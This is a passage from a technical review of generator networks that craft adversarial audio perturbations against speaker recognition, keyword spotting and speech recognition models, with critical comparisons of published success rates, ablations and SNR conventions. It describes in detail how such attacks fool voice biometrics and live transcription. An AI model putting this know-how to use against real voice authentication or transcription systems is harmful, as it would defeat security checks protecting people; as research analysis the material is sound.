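Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a flattened design on a much larger scale in *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*. In their conference slides, they describe the attacker as a residual block modelled on Baluja and Fischer's image generators. Five one-dimensional convolutions compute a perturbation, and a residual connection adds it to the speech. The attacker does no downsampling, so it can process a recording of any length.

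Each layer has filters of length 3 and up to 32 channels, which comes to fewer than 10,000 convolution weights in total, compared with 3.4 million parameters in the smallest of Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet generators. Li and colleagues widened the network's input range with dilation, which leaves gaps between the samples that a filter reads. With dilations of 1, 2, 5, 2 and 1, each output depends on 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 1) = 23 samples, or 1.4 milliseconds. One cycle of a low voice at 100 Hz lasts 160 samples, so each output depends on much less than a full cycle.

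Li and colleagues attacked SincNet, a speaker recognition model that takes the raw waveform as input and learns a set of frequency filters in its first layer. They used a public version trained on 462 speakers from TIMIT, a collection of clean recordings of read speech. This version misidentified the speaker in only 1.52% of the unaltered test sentences.

Their training loss has three terms. The attack term is the gap between SincNet's two highest logits, and it falls to zero once the true speaker no longer has the highest logit. They used logits because the softmax layer passed back almost no gradient when SincNet was confident. The second term penalises perturbations larger than a small margin. The third term uses a phoneme recogniser, a separate network that identifies speech sounds, and penalises any change in its output. They set the weights of the generator's last layer to zero at the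 start, so training began with no perturbation.

The table shows how the loss terms affect untargeted attacks. PESQ is a software estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality, with a maximum of 4.5.

| Loss terms used | Attack success | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 99.7% | 1.09 |
| Attack and size | 96.5% | 3.72 |
| Attack, size and phoneme | 99.2% | 4.20 |

With all three terms, the attack almost always succeeded, and the estimated speech quality was close to the maximum. This strongly supports borrowing image generators for audio, because the network is about as generic as a convolutional generator can be. The phoneme term, which improved both measures, is specific to speech, but the purely borrowed version without it still succeeded on 96.5% of sentences.

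Targeted attacks were less reliable, with an average success rate of 72.1% across five randomly chosen target speakers and a range from 57.6% to 91.4%. The attacker needed only 0.042 seconds of processing per second of speech on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card.

The perturbations used all frequencies but were strongest between 7 and 8 kHz, the top of the available range. In the 2021 journal version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that high-frequency attacks were more effective than low-frequency ones, and that earlier image studies had found the opposite. The design borrowed from image generators evidently didn't produce image-like perturbations. Concentrating the perturbation at high frequencies could also be a weakness outside the laboratory, since a traditional telephone line would remove the 7 to 8 kHz band.

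### One perturbation for every speaker

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adapts an image generator by Hayes and Danezis that makes universal perturbations. The network takes 100 random numbers and upsamples them into 3,200 audio samples, or 200 milliseconds of sound. The attacker repeats this pattern to cover the whole recording and cuts off any excess. Different random numbers give different patterns, and patterns made by blending two sets of numbers worked about as well.

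Against the same SincNet model, the strongest setting succeeded on 97.5% of TIMIT sentences with a PESQ of 2.13. A quieter setting reached 97.0% with a PESQ of 3.00, which Li and colleagues interpret as noticeable but not intrusive noise. High untargeted success is not very informative, because random noise also causes errors if it is loud enough. Li and colleagues therefore compared their patterns with random noise at the same SNR, and the generated patterns generally did better, except for a 600-millisecond pattern at very low volume.

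The targeted results are stronger evidence against random noise as the explanation, because random noise would rarely make the victim model identify one particular speaker. Across the same five target speakers, the universal patterns succeeded on 97.2% of sentences, compared with 72.1% for the residual attacker. Poursaeed and colleagues had found the reverse on photographs. The universal patterns may have succeeded more often because they were noisier, with an average PESQ of 2.48 compared with 3.48 for the residual attacker's perturbations.

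The method's average targeted success fell to 64.1% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings for which SincNet had to distinguish 2,484 speakers. Success rates ranged from 40.8% to 95.5% across the five target speakers. The TIMIT results therefore may not hold for larger sets of speakers.

### A larger residual generator

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetric Saliency-based Adversarial Attack To Speaker Identification*, provide a harder test of whether image generators carry over to audio. Their network was inspired by an image attack and uses one-dimensional layers. The encoder has three convolution blocks and six residual blocks, much like the ResNet generators used on images. One decoder produces noise n, and a second produces a mask m, which sets how much of the noise to keep at each sample. The perturbation is δ = ε(n ⊙ m), where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry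 by entry and ε scales the result.

The attacked model was a 34-layer residual network that identified which of 1,211 speakers was talking in recordings from VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity speech. All the attacks in the table were meant to make the network identify the speaker as a randomly chosen target. BIM-10 repeats the FGSM step ten times for each recording.

| Attack | Targeted success | SNR |
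|---|---|---|
| BIM-10, smaller budget | 63.68% | 43.49 dB |
| Yao and colleagues, ε = 0.03 | 90.0% | 43.19 dB |
| BIM-10, larger budget | 90.23% | 38.48 dB |
| Yao and colleagues, ε = 0.05 | 97.3% | 39.07 dB |
| Yao and colleagues, without the mask | 95.1% | 35.62 dB |
| Earlier generator by Li and colleagues | 65.6% | 38.56 dB |

The generator beat BIM-10 by 26 points at about 43 dB and by 7 points at about 39 dB. It took 0.41 seconds per recording, compared with 5.86 for BIM-10. BIM-10 runs ten steps, which is not many for an iterative attack, and more steps might have narrowed the gap. Even so, a residual design from image work can clearly do well on speech from many speakers.

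Yao and colleagues label the earlier generator as a universal attack but cite the journal version of *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, so it isn't clear which of the two designs from Li's group they retested. Its result of 65.6% is well below the larger network's 97.3% at nearly the same SNR. The networks differ in size, structure and training loss, so the test doesn't show which of these differences matters. It also used only one target speaker. Results varied widely across the five targets that Li's group tested, which suggests that another target could have changed the result.

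The comparison with and without the mask is more informative because the second decoder is the main difference. Adding the decoder improved success by about two points and SNR by 3.45 dB, which cut the perturbation power by more than half. In a second task, where the victim could reject unknown speakers, it added 1.3 points and 2.1 dB. This component from image work therefore seems to have been useful on speech in its own right.

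### Folding speech into an image network

Wang, Li and colleagues based the generator in *Self-attention is What You Need to Fool a Speaker Recognition System* on the Adversarial Imitation Network, an image design, and fed it the waveform directly. It has an encoder and a decoder of similar structure. The encoder contains five blocks, each with a convolution, batch normalisation and a LeakyReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Each block is followed by a residual block, and a self-attention layer sits between two of the encoder blocks. The generator adds random noise to its hidden layers during both training and use, so that the same recording can yield different adversarial examples.

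Wang and colleagues cut the audio to a fixed length and resized it because the image network uses two-dimensional convolution. Elsewhere they describe the encoder's convolutions as three-dimensional. They may mean filters three entries wide, but they don't give the dimensions of the array, so another group couldn't rebuild the network from the description.

The grid's shape matters because it determines which samples are neighbours. If the designer folds 16,384 samples into 128 rows of 128, the sample directly below another comes 128 samples, or 8 milliseconds, later. A voice at exactly 125 Hz repeats every 128 samples, so vertical neighbours fall at the same point in its cycle, but at 150 Hz they don't. The end of one row and the start of the next are consecutive in time but lie on opposite sides of the grid. Self-attention could in principle reconnect samples that folding has separated,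 which would be a good reason to include it in such a design.

### What the loss weights show

The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The distance term is the Euclidean distance between the clean and altered recordings. The output term compares SincNet's outputs for the two recordings using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The misclassification term is the true speaker's logit minus the highest logit among the other speakers, so it falls as the attack gets stronger.

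The last two terms partly work against each other, since one keeps SincNet's output close to its original answer and the other pushes it towards a wrong one. Wang and colleagues also compute the divergence from logits, which aren't probabilities and can be negative. The formula only makes sense if they convert the logits first, but they don't describe a conversion.

They attacked the same pretrained SincNet as Li and colleagues, again on TIMIT. Its accuracy on clean speech was 98.48%. The table lists all nine settings they tried. Each took about 0.7 seconds per adversarial example.

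| Distance weight | Output weight | Misclassification weight | SNR | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 37.21 dB | 96.10% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 37.22 dB | 96.32% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 39.43 dB | 94.59% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 36.99 dB | 99.78% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 38.03 dB | 98.65% |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 41.30 dB | 95.90% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 37.20 dB | 95.96% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 37.21 dB | 95.89% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 36.71 dB | 99.83% |

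Every setting fooled SincNet on more than 94% of sentences, so the attack doesn't depend on exact weights. But the distance term seems to do almost nothing. Adding it to a loss with only the misclassification term changed the SNR by 0.01 dB, and raising its weight to 100 didn't make the perturbation quieter. By contrast, Li and colleagues' attacker produced very poor speech when they trained it without a size term, so something other than the distance term is probably limiting the perturbation here, such as a cap on the output or the short training run.

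Some differences between settings are hard to attribute to the weights. Dividing 1 : 100 : 100 by 100 gives 0.01 : 1 : 1, almost the same balance as 0 : 1 : 1, yet the two settings differ by more than five points in success and 2.7 dB in SNR. Either the overall size of the loss has a large effect on training, or results vary a lot from run to run. Wang and colleagues report one result per setting, so a reader can't tell which. If the cause is run-to-run variation, the headline figure of 99.83% may be partly due to luck.

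### Comparing the attack with its rivals

Wang and colleagues compare their best success rate with the universal generator's 97.50%. The gap of 2.33 points amounts to about 32 of SincNet's 1,386 test sentences. The universal generator also has a harder task, because it must use one pattern for every recording, while Wang and colleagues' network can produce a different one for each.

The higher success rate seems to come with a louder perturbation. The published SNRs are 36.71 dB for the self-attention generator and 44.13 dB for the universal one, so the self-attention perturbation has about 5.5 times the power. Even the quietest self-attention setting, with 95.90% success at 41.30 dB, is both louder and less successful than the universal generator. Wang and colleagues also chose the universal generator's strongest setting for the comparison. Its quieter setting has a published SNR of 49.87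 dB and a success rate only half a percentage point lower.

However, these figures may not be on the same scale. Wang and colleagues use the standard formula, based on the power ratio. The formula printed in the universal generator's paper uses the square root of the power ratio, which would halve the decibels. The formula printed in *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, by the same group, uses the square of the power ratio, which would double them.

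| Formula behind the published 44.13 dB | Standard SNR | Louder perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| As printed, with signal lengths | 88.26 dB | Self-attention generator |
| Standard power ratio | 44.13 dB | Self-attention generator |
| Squared power ratio, as in the group's other paper | 22.07 dB | Universal generator |

Li and colleagues very probably didn't use the printed formula. At 88 dB, the perturbation of a recording with an RMS of 0.1 would be about an eighth of the smallest step that a 16-bit audio file can store, yet the PESQ of 2.13 indicates noise that listeners would notice. That score would fit 22 dB better than 44 dB, and if 22 dB is correct, the self-attention generator would be much quieter. The 5.5-fold difference therefore holds only if both groups used the standard formula. Wang and colleagues don't report a PESQ score for the self-attention generator, which would have helped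 to settle the question.

A comparison with the five-layer residual attacker would have been fairer, because it also responds to each recording. Wang and colleagues cite it as an inspiration but leave it out of their results. It reached 99.2% against the same victim, less than a percentage point below their best figure, with no self-attention and fewer than 10,000 convolution weights. It was probably also faster. It took 0.042 seconds to process each second of speech, so a three-second sentence would take about 0.13 seconds on an ordinary processor, while their method took 0.7 seconds per example on a machine with a graphics card.

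Two other claims about the self-attention generator are also weakly supported. Wang and colleagues call it a grey-box attack because it learns from the victim's responses. But their loss depends on SincNet's logits, and they don't describe a way to estimate gradients from queries, so training presumably used the public model's own gradients. They also claim that their adversarial examples are unusually diverse because altered recordings of one speaker can be mistaken for several different people, but they only give examples and don't measure this diversity. On the project page for the residual attacker, ten sample attacks by Li and colleagues lead to only two wrong speakers, while ten samples from Li and colleagues' universal generator lead to four. A fixed pattern can therefore produce some variety without attention or injected noise.

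Wang and colleagues changed only the loss weights between runs, so their results can't show what the self-attention layer, the residual blocks or the injected noise each contributed. Supporting the title's claim would require a comparison like Yao and colleagues' test of the mask. The self-attention generator is good evidence that an image design can fool a speaker recogniser after retraining, but the residual attacker's 99.2% makes it doubtful that self-attention is the reason.

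## The case for building the generator around the signal

The image designs that succeeded on audio did so mostly in speaker recognition, which may suit them unusually well. A voice keeps much of its character from one moment to the next, so small local changes can disturb it almost anywhere. Spoken words, music and street noise depend more on how the sound develops. Some designers therefore argue that a generator's parts should match the properties of sound that photographs lack. Their papers rely on four such properties:

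- The order of sounds matters, and related sounds can be far apart. A single spoken word covers thousands of samples.
- Sound has structure on several time scales. A vowel's waveform repeats every few milliseconds, while a musical phrase can last several seconds.
- Recordings vary in length, whereas an image classifier usually takes pictures of one fixed size.
- Live sound arrives as a stream, so an attacker who interferes with a conversation can't use words that nobody has spoken yet.

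These properties don't prove that a generator needs special parts. The five-layer attacker by Li and colleagues almost always succeeded, although each output depended on less than two milliseconds of sound. Showing that an attack gets worse without the part meant for sound would be better evidence.

### A U-Net for waveforms

Xie, Li and colleagues argue in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (2020) that the generators used on images are poorly suited to sound because sound is sequential and varies in length. Their generator, FAPG, uses Wave-U-Net, a network that Stoller, Ewert and Dixon introduced in 2018 to separate the sources in a recording, such as a singer and a band. FAPG applies one-dimensional convolutions to the waveform, shrinks it in five steps, then uses linear interpolation to enlarge it in five more.

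One FAPG network covers every target class. For each class it stores a small learned array, the class embedding, and joins it to the features at the narrowest point of the network. Phan and colleagues' earlier image generator, CAG, also used label embeddings, but at the full size of the image, which takes more memory. Separate generators for 109 target speakers would take up 259 megabytes, while FAPG takes up 3.53, so each extra speaker adds only about 11 kilobytes.

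At each training step, the attacker picks a random target class, clips the perturbation to a maximum size and lowers the victim's loss on that class. The maximum starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.03, or to 0.05 for environmental sounds. The table shows targeted success rates and the time per recording when every attack had the same final maximum and no time limit.

| Task | Accuracy on clean sound | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | FAPG |
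|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 speech commands | 89.2% | 97.92% in 9.16 s | 96.03% in 1.36 s | 97.77% in 0.05 s |
| 109 speakers | 92.8% | 98.08% in 10.74 s | 97.47% in 4.33 s | 98.35% in 0.05 s |
| 10 environmental sounds | 83.4% | 92.55% in 4.69 s | 91.74% in 1.85 s | 92.93% in 0.05 s |

FAPG matched the slower, iterative attacks on all three tasks. Its advertised 214-fold speed-up is over the Carlini-Wagner attack on speaker recognition, which took 10.74 seconds compared with FAPG's 0.05. FAPG was about 87 times faster than PGD on speaker recognition and 27 times faster on speech commands. Any generator saves time by skipping the iterations, so these speed-ups support using generators in general but provide little evidence about Wave-U-Net in particular.

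Xie and colleagues didn't train FAPG with a different backbone, so their results can't show whether Wave-U-Net was a better choice than a flattened ResNet generator. They also cropped the recordings for each task to a single length, so they didn't test the claim about varying length. Each class embedding has to match the size of the features it joins, so FAPG would probably need changes to handle recordings of other lengths.

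### A perturbation prepared in advance

FAPG needs the whole recording before it can compute a perturbation, so it can't attack live speech. UAPG, the universal version, avoids this by preparing one perturbation per target class in advance. The attacker keeps the trained FAPG network fixed and replaces its input recording with an initially random vector U of the same length. At each step, the attacker picks a target class, adds the network's output to a batch of recordings and adjusts U to lower the victim model's loss. After training, the same U yields a different perturbation for each class embedding. In earlier work on images, Poursaeed and colleagues kept the random input fixed and trained the generator instead.

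UAPG's targeted success rates were 89.90% on commands, 89.59% on speakers and 86.05% on environmental sounds, between 7 and 9 points below FAPG's. Xie and colleagues also report two large gains in fooling rate, both on speech commands and both in percentage points:

- With full access to the victim, UAPG reached 90.03%, compared with 52.78% for an earlier universal attack, UAP-HC. They give the gain as 37.22, although these figures differ by 37.25.
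- Against a victim that UAPG had not trained on, it reached 73.48%, compared with 43.5% for RAA, an earlier real-time attack. The gain is 29.98.

UAP-HC and RAA did worse than UAPG even though they are untargeted attacks, which have an easier goal. UAPG's lead over targeted universal attacks was much smaller, at 3.4 points on speakers and 0.65 points on environmental sounds. The fooling rates also count every altered recording that the victim model gets wrong, which may include some of the 11% of commands that it misclassified before the attack.

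The universal version handles streaming by using a perturbation that doesn't depend on the stream's content, so it needs no special network for sound. But it needs good timing, because training aligns the start of the perturbation with the start of each clip. An attacker who plays it over live speech can't count on that alignment.

### Small U-Nets inside a larger one

In *Speech Adversarial Sample Generation Method Based on Class-Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Yu, Hu and Ye (2024) argue that earlier attacks on speech succeeded less often because they missed the relations between patterns at short and long time scales. Their generator, CC-GAN, is a one-dimensional U-Net with eight convolutions and eight deconvolutions. Its stages consist of units called NRSU, each a small U-Net with a residual connection, so that a single stage combines fine and coarse features. Deeper stages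 use units that downsample fewer times, because Yu and colleagues found that too much downsampling there lost context and led to overfitting.

The attacker chooses the target through a second input channel. A linear layer turns the target class into a vector as long as the recording, and the network takes both as input. CC-GAN also trains against a discriminator and adds the victim's loss only in a second phase.

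The tests used ten spoken words from Speech Commands, a Google dataset of short recordings, and ten musical genres from GTZAN, a set of 1,000 music clips. Each dataset had its own victim classifier.

| Method | Success on speech | SNR on speech | Success on music | SNR on music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 92.22% | 20.27 dB | 90.58% | 26.92 dB |
| CM-GAN | 90.65% | 18.76 dB | 88.96% | 21.19 dB |
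| FGP-GAN | 93.14% | 20.36 dB | 91.64% | 21.86 dB |
| CC-GAN | 95.69% | 23.47 dB | 95.68% | 28.41 dB |

CC-GAN succeeded more often than its rivals and with quieter perturbations, so louder perturbations can't explain its lead. The most relevant rival is the plain GAN, an earlier attack on speech whose loss Yu and colleagues used as a model for their own. CC-GAN beat it by 3.47 points on speech and 5.10 on music. The comparisons with CM-GAN and FGP-GAN are weaker evidence because the paper doesn't explain how either became an attack. It cites CM-GAN to work on a generative network with a causal matrix and FGP-GAN to work on synthesising Mandarin singing.

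Yu and colleagues didn't ablate the audio-specific NRSU units, so the gain could also come from the way CC-GAN encodes the target class or from a difference in network size. The music test set, a tenth of GTZAN, comes from only 100 clips. The text describes a targeted attack, but the formula counts all misclassified inputs, so it is unclear whether a wrong answer other than the target counts as a success.

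There is also reason to doubt that the NRSU units add anything an ordinary U-Net lacks. With filters of length 32 that halve the signal's length at every layer, a feature in the first layer depends on 32 samples, or 2 milliseconds, and a feature in the eighth depends on 1 + 31 × 255 = 7,906 samples, or about half a second. The plain U-Net already covers a wide range of time scales, and its skip connections combine them in the decoder. The NRSU units may combine them better, but only an ablation could show whether they do.

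### Choosing where the noise goes

SSED, the generator by Yao and colleagues, scales its noise with a mask because some moments in a recording affect the victim model more than others. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the noise lies between −1 and 1, the mask lies between 0 and 1, and the scaling factor ε is 0.05. Noise of 0.8 with a mask of 0.5 therefore changes a sample by 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02. A loss term penalises large mask values, which encourages the generator to put noise where it has the most effect. Yao and colleagues also say that the mask concentrates the noise in the loud parts of speech, where listeners notice it less.

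Yao and colleagues found that removing the mask made the attack less effective and louder. They also tested their angular loss, which is designed for speaker recognition and pushes the victim model's internal representation of the altered voice away from that of the original speaker. Adding this loss helped only slightly. Targeted success rose from 96.8% to 97.3% when the victim model had to choose a known speaker, and from 96.9% to 98.0% when it could reject unknown ones. The SNR rose by less than 0.3 dB in both cases.

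Chen and colleagues compared SSED with MI-FGSM, an iterative form of FGSM that carries part of each step's direction into the next. They used both to attack a speaker verifier, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. They judged each attack by how much it raised the verifier's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common.

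| Speech | SNR | Equal error rate, men / women | The same after removal | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1.21% / 1.64% | – | 4.08% |
| MI-FGSM | 31.23 dB | 56.74% / 53.72% | 30.67% / 31.34% | 4.82% |
| SSED, trained with a remover | 32.43 dB | 18.62% / 19.27% | 1.31% / 1.82% | 6.94% |
| SSED, trained alone | 33.19 dB | 23.99% / 22.14% | 1.53% / 2.29% | 5.99% |

The SNR variant used here ignores differences in overall volume. For the removal column, Chen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of original and altered speech to undo the perturbations. The first SSED generator was trained jointly with its own remover, which may have made its perturbations easier to undo, so the version trained alone is the fairer test.

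At similar loudness, MI-FGSM disrupted the verifier more than twice as much as either version of SSED. Yao and colleagues had found SSED stronger than ten-step BIM, but on a targeted task with a different victim model, so the results don't necessarily conflict. After removal, SSED's effect on the verifier almost disappeared, while much of MI-FGSM's remained. Chen and colleagues suggest that the output of a feedforward network is easier for another network to learn than the output of an iterative search. If so, the weakness affects generators in general, and a mask doesn't prevent it.

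The last column shows how often a separate speech recogniser got words wrong. SSED caused more of these errors than MI-FGSM, although its perturbations were slightly quieter. One possible reason is that noise concentrated in the loud parts of speech overlaps the words. The mask may therefore hide the noise from listeners but make the recording harder for other software to process.

### Attacking words before anyone says them

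Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, go furthest in designing for a stream. Their attack, Semantic Gambit, tries to disrupt the transcription of live speech with a perturbation made for each utterance. Once the perturbation starts playing, it drowns out any clean view of the speech, so the attacker has to compute it from what came before:

1. Record an opening stretch of speech, between one and four seconds long.
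2. Transcribe it with the victim model.
3. Give the transcript to Llama 3 8B, a language model, which predicts up to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next.
4. Pass the recorded sound, the transcript and the prediction to the generator, which outputs a three-second perturbation.
5. Play the perturbation over the next three seconds of speech.

The generator's first stage applies self-attention to audio and text together, so any moment of sound can use information from any character. The audio is heavily compressed at this point, to about 13 positions per second. The second stage is a Perceiver, a network that uses a fixed set of learned queries, here 16, to collect information from an input of any length. Deconvolutions then turn the result into a waveform. The design can therefore handle inputs of varying length, although Perceivers are general-purpose networks that also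 work on images.

The victim was Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recogniser that got about 2% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings. Every attack had an SNR of 20 dB. The table gives the word error rate under attack, averaged over the four opening lengths. The delay is the gap between the end of the opening stretch and the start of the perturbation.

| Attack | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1.0 s delay |
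|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Same generator, text channel set to zero | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Same generator, actual upcoming words | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Earlier convolutional generator | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| PGD with access to the whole recording | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

Setting the text channel to zero properly ablates a part made for speech, because the architecture and training procedure stay the same. With no delay, text added an average of 12.3 points to the word error rate, and with a one-second opening it raised the rate from 15.15% to 35.63%, the attack's best result.

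A real attacker, however, can't act without delay. Xie, Cullen and colleagues measured 564 to 729 milliseconds for the full process on a powerful graphics card, nearly all of it spent on the language model. The attack therefore misses the half-second deadline and meets only the one-second one, where text added 2.8 points. Even that comparison favours the text version, because a generator without text needs only about 3 milliseconds of computation and doesn't have to wait for a language model. With no delay, the generator without text reaches 15.6%, close to Semantic Gambit's 17.0% after one second. The 1.4-point gap is only a rough estimate because the two averages come from partly different recordings, and a faster language model could widen it.

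The results also cast doubt on the idea that the attack works by predicting the next words. With no delay, giving the generator the victim's own transcript of the upcoming speech worked much worse than giving it Llama's guess. If the advantage came from foresight, the actual words should have helped at least as much. Setting the text channel to zero removes both the prediction and the transcript of the opening stretch, so the benefit could come from the transcript alone. Training a generator with the transcript but no prediction would help separate the two effects.

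Longer context didn't strengthen the attack either. With no delay, the advantage from text fell from 20.5 points to 0.7 as the opening grew from one second to four. The test sets differ because longer openings require longer recordings, but the trend doesn't support the idea that a generator needs a long history.

Semantic Gambit's lead over PGD is less impressive than it looks. PGD had access to the whole recording and could in principle have found any perturbation the generator produced. PGD's lower scores suggest that 40 steps were too few or that the step size was poorly chosen.

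The older convolutional generator is also a weak baseline. Xie, Cullen and colleagues rebuilt it for a new victim model and loudness limit, and in one setting it barely raised the error rate, from 2.02% to 2.16%. Replacing it with the new generator without text more than doubled the error rate at every delay, but some of that gain may be because the old generator was poorly trained.

A separate ablation tested the self-attention stage. With no delay, removing it lowered the average word error rate from 27.9% to 20.1%. With a half-second delay, removing it improved the attack, raising the rate from 19.2% to 22.0%, and with a one-second delay it made little difference. Xie, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that results were unstable with any delay. They also used a fixed random seed, so the gains of two or three points from text at those delays could partly be chance.

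### How much of this is specific to sound

One possible objection is that most of these generators are image designs already. The U-Net was developed for medical images. Wave-U-Net keeps its encoder, decoder and skip connections and makes the layers one-dimensional, much as Donahue and colleagues did with DCGAN. The NRSU unit closely resembles the "ReSidual U-block" of U²-Net, a network for finding the main object in a photograph. Yu and colleagues describe 3 by 3 filters, a shape used for images. Yao and colleagues say that the saliency map, on which their mask is based, comes from image processing.

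On this view, adapting an image generator and reusing one differ only in degree. Every image generator needs some change before it can process a waveform, and there is no clear boundary between a flattened U-Net and a network built for sound. Xie and colleagues' objection to image generators would then apply only to using them unchanged, which hardly anyone proposes.

The reply works well against FAPG and CC-GAN, whose results don't isolate any benefit from a part made for sound. It also covers SSED's mask, which helped but could as easily be used on a photograph. It works less well against Semantic Gambit because a stream, unlike a photograph, is still incomplete when the attack begins. The text channel addresses that problem and improved the attack, though mostly under conditions that a real attacker can't yet meet.

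The other parts with a measured benefit are two speech-related loss terms, Yao and colleagues' angular loss and the phoneme term in Li and colleagues' attacker. Neither changes the generator's layers, so a designer could add them to a generator borrowed from image work.

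## The case that the working space and the loss matter more

Other designers keep the network plain and focus on the loss and the working space, which is the representation to which the generator adds its perturbation. The working space can be the waveform, a spectrogram or a latent space (the hidden features that another trained network computes from the input).

Neural audio codecs provide one such space. A codec's encoder compresses a recording into a short series of feature vectors, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the sound from them. The 16 kHz version of the Descript Audio Codec (DAC) shortens a recording about 320 times, so one second of audio becomes 50 positions. A filter of length 3 then covers 60 milliseconds of sound, compared with less than 0.2 milliseconds on the waveform. Designers of waveform generators use dilation, downsampling and self-attention to cover longer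 stretches, but a generator that works on latents has less need for them because the encoder has already shortened the recording. The decoder may also help, because it was trained on real recordings and so should turn small changes to the latents into changes that sound fairly natural.

### A plain network inside a codec

Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, built a generator on this idea. It processes a recording in six steps:

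1. The DAC encoder, whose weights stay frozen, turns the waveform x into latents z.
2. The attacker adds an embedding of the target class, which has the same shape as z.
3. The generator takes the sum and outputs a perturbation δ for the latents. It has a linear layer, four blocks of one-dimensional convolution with batch normalisation, and a final convolution of length 1.
4. The attacker clips each entry of δ to between −2 and 2, adds δ to z and clips the result to between −5 and 5.
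5. The frozen DAC decoder turns the altered latents into a waveform.
6. A preprocessor converts the waveform into a mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands are spaced roughly as people hear pitch, and the frozen victim model classifies it.

Suppose a latent value is 4.2 and the generator outputs a change of 2.6. The first clip reduces the change to 2, which would give 6.2. The second clip lowers that to 5, so the value moves by only 0.8.

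During training, the gradient flows back from the victim model through the preprocessor and decoder to the generator. A codec normally rounds each latent vector to an entry in a fixed codebook, but the attack skips this step because rounding passes back no useful gradient. The preprocessor is differentiable so that the gradient can pass through it too.

The loss combines cross-entropy on the target class, a margin term and a penalty on the size of δ. The margin term is Carlini and Wagner's logit loss,

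max(0, highest other logit − target logit + m),

where m is the required lead. If the target's logit is 4.0, its closest rival's is 3.5 and m is 1, the term is 0.5, although the attack already works. Bhattacharya and colleagues add it because they expect the cross-entropy gradient to vanish once the target is slightly ahead. This overstates the problem. With two classes, a lead of 0.5 still leaves the gradient at 38% of its maximum, and it falls below 1% only at a lead of about 4.6. The margin term does have a different effect, since it pushes equally hard all the way to the required lead.

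Speaker verification needs another version of the loss because the victim doesn't choose between classes. It turns each recording into a vector and compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. The attack therefore uses the target speaker's vector in place of a class embedding, and replaces cross-entropy with 1 − cos(v, v_target), where v is the vector of the altered recording. The margin term becomes

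max(0, cos(v, v_source) − cos(v, v_target) + m),

where v_source belongs to the original speaker. With similarities of 0.7 to the target and 0.4 to the source, and an m of 0.5, the first term is 0.3 and the margin term is 0.2.

It is debatable how plain this design is. The attacker trains only ordinary convolutions, but these sit between an encoder and a decoder that other researchers designed for sound. The full chain resembles an image ResNet generator with pretrained outer parts. Someone who favours generators built around the signal could reasonably claim it as an example.

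The latents may also be compact only along the time axis. The generator's first convolutions have 1,024 channels. If the latents have as many, they use 51,200 numbers for one second of audio, over three times as many as the waveform.

### Results against waveform generators

Bhattacharya and colleagues compared their method with two generators that perturb the waveform directly, FAPG (the Wave-U-Net generator of Xie and colleagues) and a conditional GAN, which trains against a discriminator. The tests covered 35 spoken words (Speech Commands), ten kinds of environmental sound (UrbanSound8K), ten urban scenes (DCASE2019) and speaker verification with 251 speakers (LibriSpeech).

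| Dataset | Generator | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | FAPG | 82.08% | 80.77% | 15.3 ms |
| | Conditional GAN | 93.72% | 93.56% | 15.8 ms |
| | Codec method | 96.58% | 77.65% | 6.7 ms |
| UrbanSound8K | FAPG | 97.90% | 96.52% | 4.8 ms |
| | Conditional GAN | 79.83% | 77.13% | 23.7 ms |
| | Codec method | 99.11% | 97.17% | 3.9 ms |
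| DCASE2019 | FAPG | 97.02% | 95.80% | 9.7 ms |
| | Conditional GAN | 98.25% | 95.97% | 23.2 ms |
| | Codec method | 100% | 94.07% | 5.6 ms |
| LibriSpeech | FAPG | 81.00% | 78.40% | 80 ms |
| | Conditional GAN | Training collapsed | Training collapsed | – |
| | Codec method | 100% | 99.80% | 3.5 ms |

The codec method had the highest untargeted success on all four datasets. Its clearest win was on LibriSpeech, where it beat FAPG by 19 points in the untargeted test and 21 in the targeted one.

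On targeted Speech Commands, however, the codec method came last. Only 3.32% of clips kept their original label, but about 19% ended up as neither the original word nor the target. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that changing individual speech sounds in a one-second clip through latents is harder than shifting a continuous scene or a speaker's identity, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The codec method also trailed both rivals on targeted DCASE2019, by 1.7 and 1.9 points.

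The codec method's untargeted leads over the better rival on Speech Commands, UrbanSound8K and DCASE2019 are all below three points, and gaps that small may not mean much. In an untargeted test, every clip either keeps the right label or counts as a success, so the two shares should add up to 100%. On Speech Commands, they add up to 101% for FAPG and 98.87% for the conditional GAN.

The 100% on DCASE2019 also includes the roughly 23% of clips that the victim model got wrong before the attack.

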